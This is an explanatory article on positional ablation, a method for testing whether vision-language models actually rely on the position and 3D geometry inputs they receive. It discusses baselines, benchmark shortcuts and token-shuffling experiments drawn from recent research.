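# Positional ablation: testing whether multimodal models use the geometry they are given

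## Geometry inputs and what it means for a model to use them

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that reads images or video as well as text. Many VLMs also receive geometry, which here means any information about where things are, such as the order of the patches that make up an image, the 3D coordinates of objects, their distance from the camera, or the camera's position. Developers add geometry because VLMs that name objects well still make many mistakes about distance, direction and viewpoint. But Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Make Geometry Matter for Spatial Reasoning*, found that after standard training VLMs often made little use of the geometry, and that on videos of moving scenes a model with geometry could do worse than one without it.

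Positional ablation tests whether a model uses the geometry it is given. A tester destroys the information in one geometry channel (any part of the input that carries position), leaves the other inputs alone, and measures the change in performance. Running the test is fairly easy. Interpreting the result is harder, especially when performance doesn't change, and requires some knowledge of how position gets into a model.

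### From pixels to tokens

A language model processes a sequence of vectors, called tokens. A text token stands for a word or part of a word. For images, a separate network called the vision encoder cuts the picture into square patches and computes a vector for each one. In LLaVA-1.5, a widely studied open VLM, an image of 336 by 336 pixels becomes a 24 by 24 grid of 576 patch tokens, each covering 14 by 14 pixels, as *Don't Ask the LLM* (2026) describes. A small two-layer network then converts these vectors into the language model's input format, and they join the text tokens of the question in one sequence. The newer Qwen3-VL merges each 2 by 2 block of patch vectors into a single token, and it also adds features from three levels of the vision encoder directly to the first three layers of the language model, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025).

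Inside the language model, tokens exchange information through attention. Each token produces a query vector and a key vector, and the dot product of one token's query with another's key sets how strongly the first token draws on the second. On its own, this dot product doesn't depend on the tokens' positions, so reordering the tokens produces the same outputs in the new order. Models therefore need a position encoding, as the *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) explains.

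The dominant kind today is rotary encoding, which Su, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *RoFormer*, introduced. Picture the query and the key as two hands on a clock. The encoding turns the query's hand by an angle proportional to its position m, and the key's hand by an angle proportional to its position n. Moving both tokens ten places along turns both hands equally, so the angle between them stays the same. The attention score therefore depends on position only through the distance between the tokens:

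score = (R(m) q) · (R(n) k) = q · (R(n − m) k)

Here q is the query, k is the key, and R(m) is a rotation by the angle θm. Real models split each vector into many two-dimensional pieces and rotate each piece at its own speed θ.

LLaVA lays out an image's two-dimensional grid of patches row by row as a single sequence, which, according to *Decoupled Vision-Language System for Multimodal Understanding and Generation* (2026), sacrifices the image's spatial structure. That seems a little strong, because in a grid that is always 24 patches wide, the patch directly below another always comes 24 places later, and a model can learn that. Multimodal rotary encoding makes the layout explicit by giving every token three numbers, for time, height and width, and rotating a separate part of the vector by each. Text tokens get three equal numbers, while the patches of one frame share a time and take their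 height and width from the grid, as *Beyond Sequential Distance* (2026) explains. The positions of two patches a and b in the same image then differ by (0, h_b − h_a, w_b − w_a).

Position information also enters earlier, through the position encodings in Qwen3-VL's vision encoder. A patch token's content can therefore indicate where the patch came from before the language model applies its own position encoding.

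### How a model receives the third dimension

Patch order and patch coordinates describe a flat picture. For depth, early 3D language models took explicit measurements: depth maps (the distance from the camera at each pixel), point clouds (sets of points in space), or ready-made 3D maps. Developers can also attach coordinates to objects or patches, and supply camera poses (the camera's position and orientation for each frame), which place several views in the same space. Zhang and colleagues point out that such inputs usually need extra sensors or a reconstruction step and can be noisy.

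Recent models more often use a geometry encoder, a pretrained network such as VGGT that estimates 3D structure from ordinary images. The VLM receives the encoder's internal features, not measured coordinates. This complicates ablation because the encoder computes those features from the same pixels that the VLM already has. Deleting the features removes a convenient form of the information but leaves the pixels it came from.

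There are two basic ways to connect the features. A developer can add them to the image tokens:

F = F_V + MLP(F_G)

where F_V are the image tokens, F_G are the geometry features after resizing to the same grid, and MLP is a small network that matches their dimensions. The sequence stays the same length and each token now mixes appearance with geometry. The alternative is to append the geometry as tokens of its own. Xun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GT-VLM*, do this. For every frame their model places 17 tokens about the camera and the scene as a whole, and then a grid of local geometry tokens, in front of the image tokens. The local tokens carry rotary coordinates that match the image regions they describe. Other designs use camera features to adjust the spatial ones, or feed geometry into several layers of the language model.

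If a model appends geometry as a separate token, a tester can blank that token and leave the image untouched. If the model adds geometry to the image features instead, the tester has to step in before the sum, because afterwards there is no separate geometry left to remove.

### Four claims that sound alike

"The model uses depth" can mean that the input contains depth, that the model's internal states encode it, that the model's answers depend on it, or that the model performs better with it. People confuse these meanings, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the next.

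Researchers can check whether the input contains the information by examining the data, without running the model. To test whether the model encodes it, they usually train a probe, a simple predictor that reads some quantity from the model's hidden states, the vectors it computes for each token at each layer. In *CueClash* (2026), a probe recovered depth with an R² of 0.86 from the same tokens that the language model received, although the maps that the probed models drew lost much of that information. A successful probe shows that the information is available, but not whether the model uses it. Nor does the failure of a linear probe prove that the model can't use the information. *When Depth Is Better Told Than Shown* (2026) reports that the error of a linear depth probe on Qwen3-VL rose about twelvefold between the first layer and the last, yet the model could still use depth when the researchers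 wrote it into the first layer in a simpler form.

A model can encode geometry accurately and still rely on it very little. Zou and Marttinen (2026), in *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models*, rendered scenes in which the farther object appears lower in the image, the reverse of the usual pattern in photographs. A readout of Qwen3-VL-8B's internal states gave the correct depth order in 99.0% of these scenes, but the model answered correctly in only 42.8%. Strengthening the depth signal inside the model raised accuracy to 71.4%, so its answers could respond to depth, but by default it relied on height in the image. Wang and Xu (2026), in *Knowing Isn't Always Saying*, studied ten vision-language models and found that spatial signals in the hidden states influenced the answer only from the middle layers onward, and that the format of the prompt could suppress this influence.

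Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Decodable Is Not Grounded*, give probably the clearest warning against inferring from a probe that a model uses the information the probe decodes. They asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B about directions from the camera's viewpoint, once with the real photograph and once with a plain grey image of the same size. All figures below are percentages, and guessing would score 50.

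| Direction | Probe accuracy | Answers, real image | Answers, grey image | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right | 84.9 | 82.4 | 49.4 | 33.0 |
| Above or below | 94.1 | 58.5 | 59.6 | −1.1 |
| In front or behind | 77.2 | 31.4 | 45.1 | −13.7 |

The probe did best on above and below, the one direction for which the image made no difference. The model mostly answered "above" whatever the picture showed. Liao and colleagues found an intervention that raised accuracy there from 59% to 79%, but it worked about as well on the grey image, so the gain does not by itself show that the intervention recovered hidden knowledge. For front and behind, the model used the image but got the relation backwards, so removing the image helped. This experiment removed the whole picture rather than a geometry channel, but the same reasoning applies directly to removing a geometry channel.

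Benefit is different again, because it compares two trained models. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Multimodal Rotary Positional Embedding in Vision-Language Models*, gave all patches in an image the same height and width coordinates whenever patches attended to one another. In the released Qwen3-VL-2B, accuracy at locating a described object collapsed from 82.4% to 18.5%. The team then trained two versions of that design, one with distinct patch coordinates and one without. They scored 82.5% and 82.2%. The released model relied on the coordinates for 64 points of accuracy, and having them during training was worth 0.3. (The benefit was larger on a stricter measure of box placement, about 4 points for a 4B model.)

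### Reliance as a number

Ablation at test time addresses reliance. The weights stay fixed, only the input changes, and

reliance = score with the channel intact − score with the channel ablated

Xun and colleagues ran this test on GT-VLM with 5,130 questions about videos. The model scored 67.42% with the correct geometry. With real geometry from a different scene it scored 63.52%, a reliance of 3.90 points (95% interval 2.69 to 5.08). With zeros in place of the geometry it scored 58.54%, a reliance of 8.88 points (7.30 to 10.53). Zeros remove the geometric information, but they are also unlike anything in the model's training data, and that distribution shift can lower the score by itself. A reliance figure therefore means little without knowing which replacement and test questions were used.

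The method is much older than VLMs. *Random Forests* (Breiman, 2001) used it to measure which variables mattered to a forest, a classifier that outputs the most common prediction among many decision trees. For each tree, Breiman took the examples the tree had not seen in training, shuffled the values of one variable among them, and recorded how much the forest's error rose. This became known as permutation importance. In one test, the task was to guess the party of each of 435 members of the US Congress from 16 of their votes. Shuffling one particular vote tripled the error, and a forest trained on only that vote did about as well as one trained on all 16.

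On Breiman's diabetes data, the random forest relied on a variable it barely needed. The variable ranked second in importance under shuffling, but adding it to the top variable cut the error only from 29.7% to 29.4%, because the two carried some of the same information.

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, put the idea on a formal footing. They define model reliance as the ratio of two expected losses:

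MR = e_switch / e_orig

The ratio compares the model's loss when the variable is taken from another, independently drawn example with its ordinary loss, which is the denominator. The swap makes the variable uninformative but preserves its overall distribution. A ratio of 1 means no reliance, and a ratio of 2 means that the loss doubles. Fisher and colleagues also allow the difference between the two losses, which suits benchmark accuracies better. A ratio below 1 can occur when a model has the direction of a relationship wrong, as Qwen2.5-VL-7B did with front and behind. They use a separate term, algorithm reliance, for training once with the variable and once without it, because comparing the two resulting models does not measure how much either relies on any variable. They also stress that equally accurate models can rely on different variables, so a finding about one VLM is weak evidence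 about another.

Frank, Bugliarello and Elliott (2021), in *Vision-and-Language or Vision-for-Language?*, applied input ablation to early vision-language models. They hid words in captions and had five models fill them in, with the image intact, with the matching object removed, or with all image content removed. They replaced removed regions with the average feature vector, so that the replacement resembled ordinary input but carried no information. Removing the image made word prediction up to 25% worse, while removing the caption made object-category prediction only 1% to 10% worse. They described the hypothesis that a model uses an input as falsifiable "if the ablation leads to no change".

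Their follow-up work gives reasons to interpret that sentence cautiously. An automatic detector produced the object categories, which were much noisier than the team expected, so the caption may not have helped with that task. Image regions also overlapped, so traces of a removed object remained in neighbouring regions. When the team removed more of these neighbours, the models did worse.

### An invented example

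Suppose a model receives a photograph of a room and a list of objects with floor coordinates in metres: door (0, 0), red chair (1, 1), blue chair (4, 3), lamp (5, 0). The model is asked which chair is nearer the door. The red chair is 1.4 metres away and the blue one is 5, so the answer is the red chair.

The tester now shuffles the coordinates among the objects. The door gets (4, 3), the red chair (0, 0), the blue chair (5, 0) and the lamp (1, 1). With these coordinates, the red chair is 5 metres from the door and the blue chair is 3.2 metres from it, so a model that relies on the coordinates will answer blue. The photograph and question have not changed, and the tester still counts red as correct.

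Suppose the test has 200 such questions about different rooms, and the intact score is 80%. A random shuffle is equally likely to point to either chair, so a model that used only the coordinates would drop to about 50%. A drop to 70% would suggest that the coordinates decide some answers, or that the model weighs them against the photograph. In either case the tester should check whether the new answers follow the shuffled coordinates, because a list that contradicts the picture might also just disrupt the model's processing. A rise to 85% would mean that the original coordinates had been lowering the score.

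If the score stays at 80%, the tempting conclusion is that the model ignores the coordinates. It may well be right. But an unchanged score has at least six other explanations:

- The questions do not need the coordinates. Perhaps the wording gives the answer away, or the chair that the question names first is nearly always the nearer one.
- Position reaches the answer by a redundant route, a second path that the shuffle left open. The photograph may show both chairs and the door.
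- The shuffle missed its target. If the code moves each object's name along with its coordinates, only the order of the list changes and every chair stays where it was.
- The model cannot do the task at all. With an intact score of 50%, there would have been nowhere to fall.
- The test is too small. On 200 questions a score of 80% has a standard error of about 2.8 points, and a real drop of two points would disappear in the noise.
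- Gains and losses cancel. If 15 answers go from right to wrong and 15 from wrong to right, the score does not move, although the coordinates changed 30 answers.

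## Checking that the questions cannot be answered without geometry

An unchanged score can mislead in six ways. The easiest to rule out is that the questions don't need the coordinates, because a tester can check this without using the model under test. The tester measures how well a baseline without the geometry does on the same questions.

Suppose a program that reads only the wording gets 76% of the 200 chair questions right, perhaps because the chair named first is usually the nearer one. The model scored 80%. If it uses the same pattern, its score may fall by only about four points when the coordinates are destroyed, which is not much more than the standard error of 2.8 points. The drop could be larger, because the model may rely on coordinates even for questions it could answer from the wording. But if the score doesn't fall, the tester learns almost nothing about whether the model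 uses the coordinates.

More generally, suppose that a fraction f of the questions needs geometry, that the model answers a fraction a of those correctly, and that it would get a fraction c of them right by guessing. If its other answers don't depend on the channel, then

largest drop = f × (a − c)

With f = 0.2, a = 0.7 and c = 0.5, that is four points, even for a model that uses the geometry whenever a question requires it.

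### A model that reads only the text

The first check is to fine-tune a language model on the questions and answers, with no image or 3D input, and measure its score. Ma, Sun and colleagues did this for SQA3D, a popular benchmark about scanned indoor rooms, in *Do 3D Large Language Models Really Understand 3D Spatial Relationships?* (2026). Each SQA3D item describes where an observer stands and then asks a question such as "What is on my right?" LEO, a 3D language model that reads a point cloud for each object, matched the reference answer 52.2% of the time under a slightly lenient matching rule. A "blind" copy of LEO, fine-tuned on text alone, scored 50.6%. On ScanQA, another benchmark about scanned rooms, the blind copy scored 33.0% and LEO scored 32.3%.

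Chat-Scene, another 3D language model, did better. It scored 57.2% against 51.4% for its blind copy, so the 3D input helped, but the blind copy still reached about nine tenths of the full model's score.

Fine-tuning the blind copy matters a lot. When Ma and colleagues took the 3D input away from the ordinary LEO at test time, it scored 43.3%, about seven points below the copy fine-tuned without 3D input. Using 43.3% as the text-only baseline would have credited the 3D input with nine points instead of fewer than two. In the same set of ablations, deleting the description of where the observer stands lowered LEO's score by only half a point, although a question about what is on the observer's right has no definite answer without that description.

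Many benchmarks have no training set, which makes fine-tuning awkward. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, therefore use cross-validation. They split the test questions into five parts, fine-tune a language model on the text of four, test it on the fifth, and repeat until every question has been answered by a model that was not trained on it. This raised the blind score of Qwen2-7B by 17.9 points, to 42.7, on VSI-Bench, which has 5,130 questions about videos of rooms. On CV-Bench, whose questions are about single images, the score rose by 13.1 points.

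A text-only check can miss questions that are answerable from text if the model has not been fine-tuned. Without fine-tuning, Qwen2-7B scored 25.5 on the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench and 24.2 on MMStar, a benchmark whose designers had selected questions that need the image. Both scores are close to chance, so both benchmarks appeared to require visual input. Fine-tuning then added 13.6 points on VSI-Bench and 5.4 on MMStar. These gains are a lower bound on how much the text gives away, since a stronger text-only model might score higher.

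### A model that sees only images

A question that can't be answered without the picture may still be answerable without the point cloud or depth map. Jin, He and Yang (2025) tested this in *Revisiting 3D LLM Benchmarks* by rendering point clouds as ordinary pictures and showing them to VLMs. On 3D MM-Vet, which asks about single objects, GPT-4o scored 58.1 from one picture, against 43.2 for the best 3D model. GPT-4o also outscored the 3D models at captioning objects, by smaller margins.

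On whole rooms the order reversed. On SQA3D, GPT-4o got 44.8% from a bird's-eye picture, and the best 3D model got 52.6%. On ScanQA, the better of two VLMs scored 51.2 on CIDEr, a measure of overlap with the reference answers, and LEO scored 101.4. Showing four side views instead of one from above added only about three points. Using the reference answers to pick the best of five views for each question raised the score to 71.2, still far below LEO's.

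The blind copy of LEO, which had no 3D input, did as well on ScanQA as the full LEO, so LEO's lead over the image models there probably has little to do with 3D. The lead more likely comes from training. LEO had trained on this benchmark or similar tasks and had learned what its answers look like, whereas the VLMs had a few examples in the prompt. Jin and colleagues mention this limitation and describe a case in which "at my back" scored zero because the reference answer was "back". Their results therefore don't establish their claim that the tasks on which images fall behind are the ones that truly involve 3D abilities. To test that claim, an image-only baseline needs the same fine-tuning as the model it is meant to stand in for.

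*The Point, the Vision and the Text* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared all three kinds of input. Its benchmark, ScanReQA, takes relations from ScanQA, such as a lamp standing to the left of a bed, and turns each into four questions that approach it from either object's side. Text models received a list of objects with their locations and sizes, VLMs received 64 video frames, and 3D models received point clouds. The best models got all four questions right for only 4.6% of relations from text, 9.2% from images without fine-tuning, 11.2% from point clouds (LEO), and 12.2% from images with fine-tuning (GPT4Scene). Video-3D-LLM, the other fine-tuned image model, scored 10.3%, but the label "image-only" fits it loosely, since *GeoReader* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the models that add spatial positions to their visual input.

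The more useful comparison masks parts of the input to one model at a time. These are the percentages of single ScanReQA questions that each 3D model answered correctly:

| Model | Everything masked | Images or colour only | Point positions only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEO | 21.7 | 25.2 | 35.9 | 43.5 |
| LL3DA | 7.9 | 4.5 | 24.3 | 24.1 |
| Chat-Scene | 28.8 | 35.3 | 27.0 | 36.9 |
| 3D-LLM | 27.3 | 34.2 | 28.5 | 35.2 |
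| Chat-3D | 23.9 | 23.9 | 23.4 | 23.1 |

Point clouds clearly helped two of these models. LEO scored 18.3 points higher with positions than without them, and LL3DA scored 19.6 points higher. I would trust the LEO figure more, because LL3DA did worse without positions than with no point cloud at all, which looks more like a model that has stopped working than one that is guessing.

Adding positions to the images raised the scores of Chat-Scene and 3D-LLM by less than two points. With everything but the question masked, both models kept more than three quarters of their full score, so most of their correct answers on this benchmark came from the question alone.

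A much cruder image-only baseline is to always choose the object whose outline reaches lower in the picture. In *Learning and Reasoning with Geometry*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that this rule answers 85.3% of the depth questions in CV-Bench correctly. Because the rule uses position in the image, shuffling patches might well hurt a model that follows it, but removing a depth map wouldn't.

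### Averages and common answers

For questions that ask for a number, the baseline to beat is the average. The supplement to *Beyond 3D VQAs* (2026) tests this on VSI-Bench. The researchers averaged the sizes in the benchmark's own answers, added the averages to the prompt (a sofa is 181 cm, a room is 20.5 square metres), and asked LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B the same questions again. They compared it with VLM-3R, which has a geometry encoder. Scores run from 0 to 1, with partial credit for near misses.

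| Question | 7B model | 7B model with averages | VLM-3R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object size | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Room size | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| Distance between objects | 0.14 | 0.61 | 0.49 |

On distance questions, a model given averages in a sentence of text scored higher than VLM-3R, which uses a geometry encoder. A 72B model given the same information reached 0.57, also above VLM-3R. The result has two weaknesses. The averages came from the test answers, which a model would not have in a fair test, and the supplement lists averages for objects and rooms without explaining which average was given for the distance questions. VLM-3R stayed far ahead on room size, so the averages don't explain all of its performance.

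Brown and colleagues avoid the first weakness by computing averages only from questions outside the part they are scoring. A random forest given no images, relying almost entirely on the typical size of each kind of object, scored 61.4% on object size. VLM-3R's 0.69 is only about eight points higher. The same team found that more than half of VSI-Bench's counting answers are "2". In CV-Bench's depth questions, books are the closer object in 60 of 64 cases and a bookcase in none of 42, so a model that recognises the objects can often answer without using depth.

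### Chance level and floor effects

The last baseline is guessing. For multiple-choice questions, a tester can calculate chance accuracy from the number of options, which may vary between questions. On CV-Bench, chance accuracy averages 41.8%. Open-ended questions have no natural chance level, so the tester has to use the accuracy of the text-only model or of always giving the most common answer.

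If a model scores at chance with all its inputs, removing one can't be expected to lower its score, which statisticians call a floor effect. Chat-3D is a clear example in the table of masked inputs. It scored no better with all its inputs than with none. Removing the point positions changed its score by less than one point, but we can't tell from this whether the model ignores geometry or can't do the task.

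A model can also score at or below chance because it doesn't answer in the required form. On ScanReQA's multiple-choice questions about object coordinates, LEO got 0.3% right, far below guessing, and 99.2% of its responses had nothing to do with the question. Point positions raised LEO's score on the other ScanReQA questions by 18 points. An ablation on the coordinate questions alone would have missed this gain.

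A sensible rule is to go ahead with the ablation only if the intact model beats the best geometry-free baseline by clearly more than the smallest drop the test can detect. Otherwise, the tester needs other questions or a better model.

### Removing the guessable questions

One remedy is to delete the questions that a blind model gets right. Ma and colleagues took three 3D language models (LEO, Chat-Scene and 3D-LLM), made a blind copy of each, and removed every SQA3D question that at least one model and its blind copy both answered correctly. They also removed questions that GPT-4o-mini could answer from the text. One of the removed questions asked which instrument in front of the observer is "ebony and ivory". The remaining 1,485 of 3,519 questions form Real-3DQA.

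Exact-match scores fell by 27.5 to 41.6 points across five models. GPT4Scene dropped from 60.6% to 33.1%, LEO from 49.4% to 14.3%, and Chat-3D v2 from 45.0% to 3.4%.

Part of this drop comes from the filtering itself. If two people answer yes-or-no questions by tossing coins, they will both be right on a quarter of the questions, on average. Removing those questions lowers each person's accuracy from a half to a third. The same arithmetic affects the three models used for the filtering. It doesn't fully explain the drops, because the two models that weren't used had both the smallest drop (GPT4Scene) and the largest (Chat-3D v2).

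The lead of a full model over its blind copy is better evidence than the drop, but filtering can inflate it. Under the lenient matching rule, LEO's lead grew from 1.6 to 5.5 points after filtering, and Chat-Scene's grew from 5.8 to 7.7. Deleting questions that both versions get right doesn't change how many more the full model gets right, but it divides that number by a smaller total. Going from 3,519 questions to 1,485 in this way would by itself raise a lead of 1.6 points to 3.8.

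Brown and colleagues' design avoids most of this. They filtered VSI-Bench using statistics of the answers, not responses from the models they later tested, and compared the result with deleting the same number of questions at random. Filtering widened the gap between a fine-tuned LLaVA-Video-7B's scores with and without the video from 12.4 points to 16.7, while random deletion left it at 12.4.

Such filtering may leave an unrepresentative set of questions. A blind model does best on typical rooms with typical answers, so removing the questions it gets right leaves unusual scenes, rare answers and probably a larger share of labelling mistakes. Which questions are removed also depends on the blind model, and Brown and colleagues conclude that there is "no single correct pruned set". They had a language model pick 200 questions for removal and a random forest pick 1,000, and the two lists shared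 only 68. Their filter also distorted the mix of topics, removing 86% of the medium-difficulty direction questions and 2% of the easy ones.

Ma and colleagues' use of several blind models partly answers this objection, because the result depends less on the quirks of any one model. They also found that LEO's score on the filtered questions rose from 19.1% to 29.3% after they retrained it with more weight on answers to which the blind copy gave low probability. That rise would be hard to explain if the remaining questions were mostly noise. The objection still seems right to me, within limits, so a tester should report the ablation on both the full set and the filtered one.

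 Filtering also pushes models towards the floor. On Real-3DQA, Chat-3D v2 has 3.4 points left to lose.

### Writing questions that need geometry

Writing questions that a blind model can't answer in the first place is cleaner. The simplest way is to keep the same objects and change their positions, so that knowing what the objects are gives no hint about where they are. *What's "up" with vision-language models?* (2023) uses tripod photographs of pairs of household objects, in which little changes except where the objects stand. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) does the same with drawn shapes in random positions.

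Pairs of questions with opposite answers make the test stricter, especially if a model gets credit only when both answers are right. There are two ways to build them, and they don't rule out the same shortcuts. *Why Far Looks Up* (2026) keeps the image and swaps the objects in the question. For example, the first version might ask on which side of the sofa a plant stands, and the second on which side of the plant the sofa stands. A model that always answers "left" gets one of these wrong, but a text-only model could still answer both versions of a question about a lamp and a table from the fact that lamps usually stand on tables. Swapping the objects in the scene and keeping the question rules out this shortcut, because a text-only model that always gives the same answer to the same words can't get both right.

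*Who Is Left of Whom?* (2026) uses both kinds of swap. On the tripod photographs, LLaVA-1.6-Mistral answered 88.9% of the original questions correctly. However, it got both members right in only 81.0% of pairs when the question changed and 78.3% when the objects moved. *Do 3D Large Language Models Really Use 3D Evidence?* (2026) applies the idea to 3D scans, for instance by moving a lamp from above a table to below it.

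Ma and colleagues turned the observer instead of the objects. They took 750 questions, rotated the described viewpoint by 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and updated the answers, which gave 3,000 questions in groups of four. The best model, GPT4Scene, got at least one of the four right in 55.5% of groups and all four in 0.5%. The team reads this as an almost complete failure of consistency. But GPT4Scene's accuracy over all 3,000 questions was only 18.2%, and a model that gets each question right with that probability, independently of the others, would produce nearly the same pattern:

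| Viewpoints answered correctly | GPT4Scene (%) | Independent answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 55.5 | 55.2 |
| At least two | 14.3 | 15.4 |
| At least three | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| All four | 0.5 | 0.1 |

A model that fully understood 18% of the rooms and nothing about the rest would have scored about 18% in every row, so the result counts against that kind of understanding. But the steep fall from the first row to the last is mostly due to low accuracy combined with the requirement that all four answers be right, so it isn't separate evidence of trouble with rotation.

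Balancing a known shortcut is another option. Yang and colleagues built 3DCueBench, 800 questions about depth and distance, so that simple rules about position in the picture favour the right answer in half of the cases and the wrong one in the other half. On the distance questions where the rule misleads, GPT-5.5 scored 35.7%, well below guessing. They also controlled how finely a model must measure, using the relative gap

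g = |d_a − d_b| / max(d_a, d_b)

where d_a and d_b are the two distances under comparison. Objects 2.0 and 2.2 metres away have a gap of 0.09. Smaller gaps make harder questions, and CV-Bench's depth questions have none below 0.16.

The choice of questions strongly affected how useful geometry appeared. Yang and colleagues' own model can generate a depth map before it answers. Generating the map raised its accuracy by 6.0 points on CV-Bench's 3D questions, where accuracy was already above 90%, and by 15.9 points on 3DCueBench. Within 3DCueBench, the gain was 23.0 points for the smallest gaps and 5.0 for the largest.

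If writing new questions is impractical, a tester can split an existing benchmark by what each question needs. Li and colleagues did this when they compared a VLM trained with geometry against one trained without it. Training with geometry raised scores on questions that need metric geometry (actual distances and angles), by as much as 14.3 points on one set of relative-distance questions. Scores on the other questions didn't change, so an average over all questions would have understated the gain. In an ablation, the other questions also help check the method. If destroying the geometry lowers scores on them too, the replacement is probably disrupting the model in some other way.

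## Finding every route by which position reaches the answer

Even when the questions need geometry, a model may get it from a source the tester has not ablated. In the invented room, the photograph shows where the chairs stand, so a model can answer correctly without the list of coordinates. Some of these redundant sources are visible in the input. Others are in the model's architecture, and an experiment with LLaVA shows how much harder they make it to interpret an ablation.

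### Shuffling LLaVA's image tokens

Jianing Qi and colleagues ran the experiment in *Beyond Semantics*. They let LLaVA-1.5 7B turn each image into its 576 tokens, put the tokens in a random order, and passed them to the language model. Accuracy (in percent) barely changed:

| Benchmark | Original order | Shuffled | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GQA | 61.36 | 58.62 | −2.74 |
| VQAv2 | 78.2 | 77.35 | −0.85 |
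| CV-Bench 2D | 56.59 | 56.26 | −0.33 |
| POPE | 87.3 | 87.10 | −0.2 |

The team concluded that VLMs tend to treat an image as a "bag-of-tokens", a collection whose order matters little.

In a second experiment, Qi and colleagues averaged neighbouring tokens, cutting the number from 576 to 256, 64, 16 and finally 1, and retrained the model at each size. With one token for the whole image, scores on GQA, POPE and CV-Bench 2D fell by at most 8.5%. Because the models were retrained, the experiment measures how much having many tokens helps, rather than how much the released model relies on them. The averaged token may also preserve some of the layout, if the original tokens carried any. Qi and colleagues suggest that the models may rely mostly on what the objects are, or that the benchmarks may depend too little on where they are.

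The benchmarks probably explain part of the shuffle result too. POPE only asks whether an object is in the picture. Rösch and Libovický (2023), in *Probing the Role of Positional Information in Vision-Language Models*, put the share of VQAv2 questions with spatial relations at under 3%. In GQA's development test set, they found words such as "left" and "right" in 16.3% of questions, words about height in 9.6% and words about depth in 10.7%. The average loss of 2.74 points on GQA could therefore hide a substantial reliance on token order. Suppose that Qi and colleagues' GQA questions had the same mix, and that the whole loss fell on questions with such words. These make up at most 37% of the total, so accuracy on them fell by at least 7 points. If only the left-right questions suffered, accuracy on those fell by about 17 points.

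The CV-Bench 2D result is harder to dismiss, because the benchmark includes questions about spatial relations. However, LLaVA scored only about 15 points above the average chance level for CV-Bench as a whole, so its score had limited room to drop.

Qi and colleagues attribute the model's insensitivity to order to the length of the image vectors. In 5,000 pairs of images and captions, the image tokens entered the language model with lengths between about 10 and 1,000, and the text tokens with lengths between about 0.3 and 1. Rotary encoding turns queries and keys without changing their lengths, so the attention score is

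score = |q| |k| cos φ / √d

where φ is the angle between the query and the key after rotation, and d is the number of dimensions. On this account, long image vectors would produce huge scores and crowd out the text, so the model learns during training to scale those scores down. The image then receives little attention, and position has little influence because it acts through attention.

This explanation is incomplete because length multiplies the whole score, including the part that depends on position, so it doesn't weaken position relative to content. LLaVA's language model also normalises every token before it computes attention, which should remove most of the difference in length before it reaches the queries and keys. Cheng, Zhang and Qiu (2026) inspected this step in *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*. Length could still matter because each layer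 adds its output to the token, and a small addition barely changes a very long vector. Retraining with rescaled image tokens raised the CV-Bench 2D score by 3.3 points, so length may well play some part, but this result doesn't confirm the proposed mechanism.

The team's synthetic benchmark is better suited to a shuffle test than the standard benchmarks. It contains 3,000 questions about two to six drawn shapes in random positions, such as "What color is at the bottom of the image?" LLaVA-1.5 answered 79.6% of the questions about colour and absolute position correctly, which it couldn't have done from an unordered set of tokens with no location information. The main text reports no shuffle on these questions. If accuracy held up after shuffling, the tokens must carry their own locations, whereas a collapse would mean that order matters and the standard benchmarks failed to reveal it.

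### Tokens that carry their own location

Shuffling image tokens destroys their order but may not remove information about where they came from in the image. LLaVA-1.5's vision encoder adds a learned position vector to every patch before its first layer. If that information survives to the encoder's output, each token still encodes its original location after the shuffle.

Encoders differ in how they put position into image tokens. *Replay Before You Reply* (2026) points out that Gemma 3's encoder adds a learned vector to each patch, so even a uniformly coloured image gives tokens that differ from place to place. Qwen2.5-VL's encoder adds no such vector and instead uses rotary encoding inside attention. Its tokens for a uniform image should all be identical, because attention takes weighted averages, and averaging identical vectors gives the same vector whatever the weights. Position affects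 these tokens only when the image varies, because each patch then takes in a different mix of its surroundings.

It is less clear whether the numbering survives in LLaVA. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) used linear classifiers to read each token's row and column from every layer. Position was readable in the early layers of the vision encoder but had largely vanished by the last ones. It was also hard to read at the start of the language model, but quickly became easier and was most readable around layer 12 in LLaVA-7B. The language model seemed to rebuild the grid by estimating where each row of patches ended. *Grounding-Aware Token Pruning* (2025) reports the same fading in the encoder and argues that the language model therefore depends on its own position numbers to locate objects.

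This counts against the idea that LLaVA's tokens clearly encode their positions, but doesn't rule it out. A linear classifier can miss information, and a token that doesn't reveal its exact column may still indicate the left side of the picture. But if the language model normally rebuilds the grid from the order of the tokens, shuffling them should make it misplace patches and do worse on questions about left and right. The drop on GQA fits that prediction, but the tiny drop on CV-Bench 2D doesn't, so the question remains open for LLaVA-1.5.

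### Removing position from the tokens themselves

The evidence is much better for some newer models. In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) used pictures of three items in a row or column and asked, for example, for the colour of the square to the left of the green one. They first trained probes to read an item's place (such as left, middle or right) from its tokens as these entered the language model. The probes were nearly perfect, and they also worked on the empty background above and below each item, so information about place ran in strips across the picture.

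The model used these strips. When the team swapped only the tokens of the left and right squares, the answer didn't reliably change, but it flipped when they swapped the background strips as well. A tester who altered only the tokens showing the objects could easily have concluded that the model doesn't use position from the encoder.

To remove position from the tokens, Cui and colleagues replaced each item's tokens with tokens of the same item photographed, so to speak, alone in the middle of an otherwise empty image. They replaced the background with tokens from an empty image. The sequence kept its order, so this is close to the reverse of the LLaVA shuffle. Accuracy before and after was as follows, with chance at 0.33:

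| Model | Squares | Shapes | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 1.00 → 0.60 | 1.00 → 0.62 | 1.00 → 0.43 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 1.00 → 0.62 | 1.00 → 0.51 | 0.96 → 0.19 |
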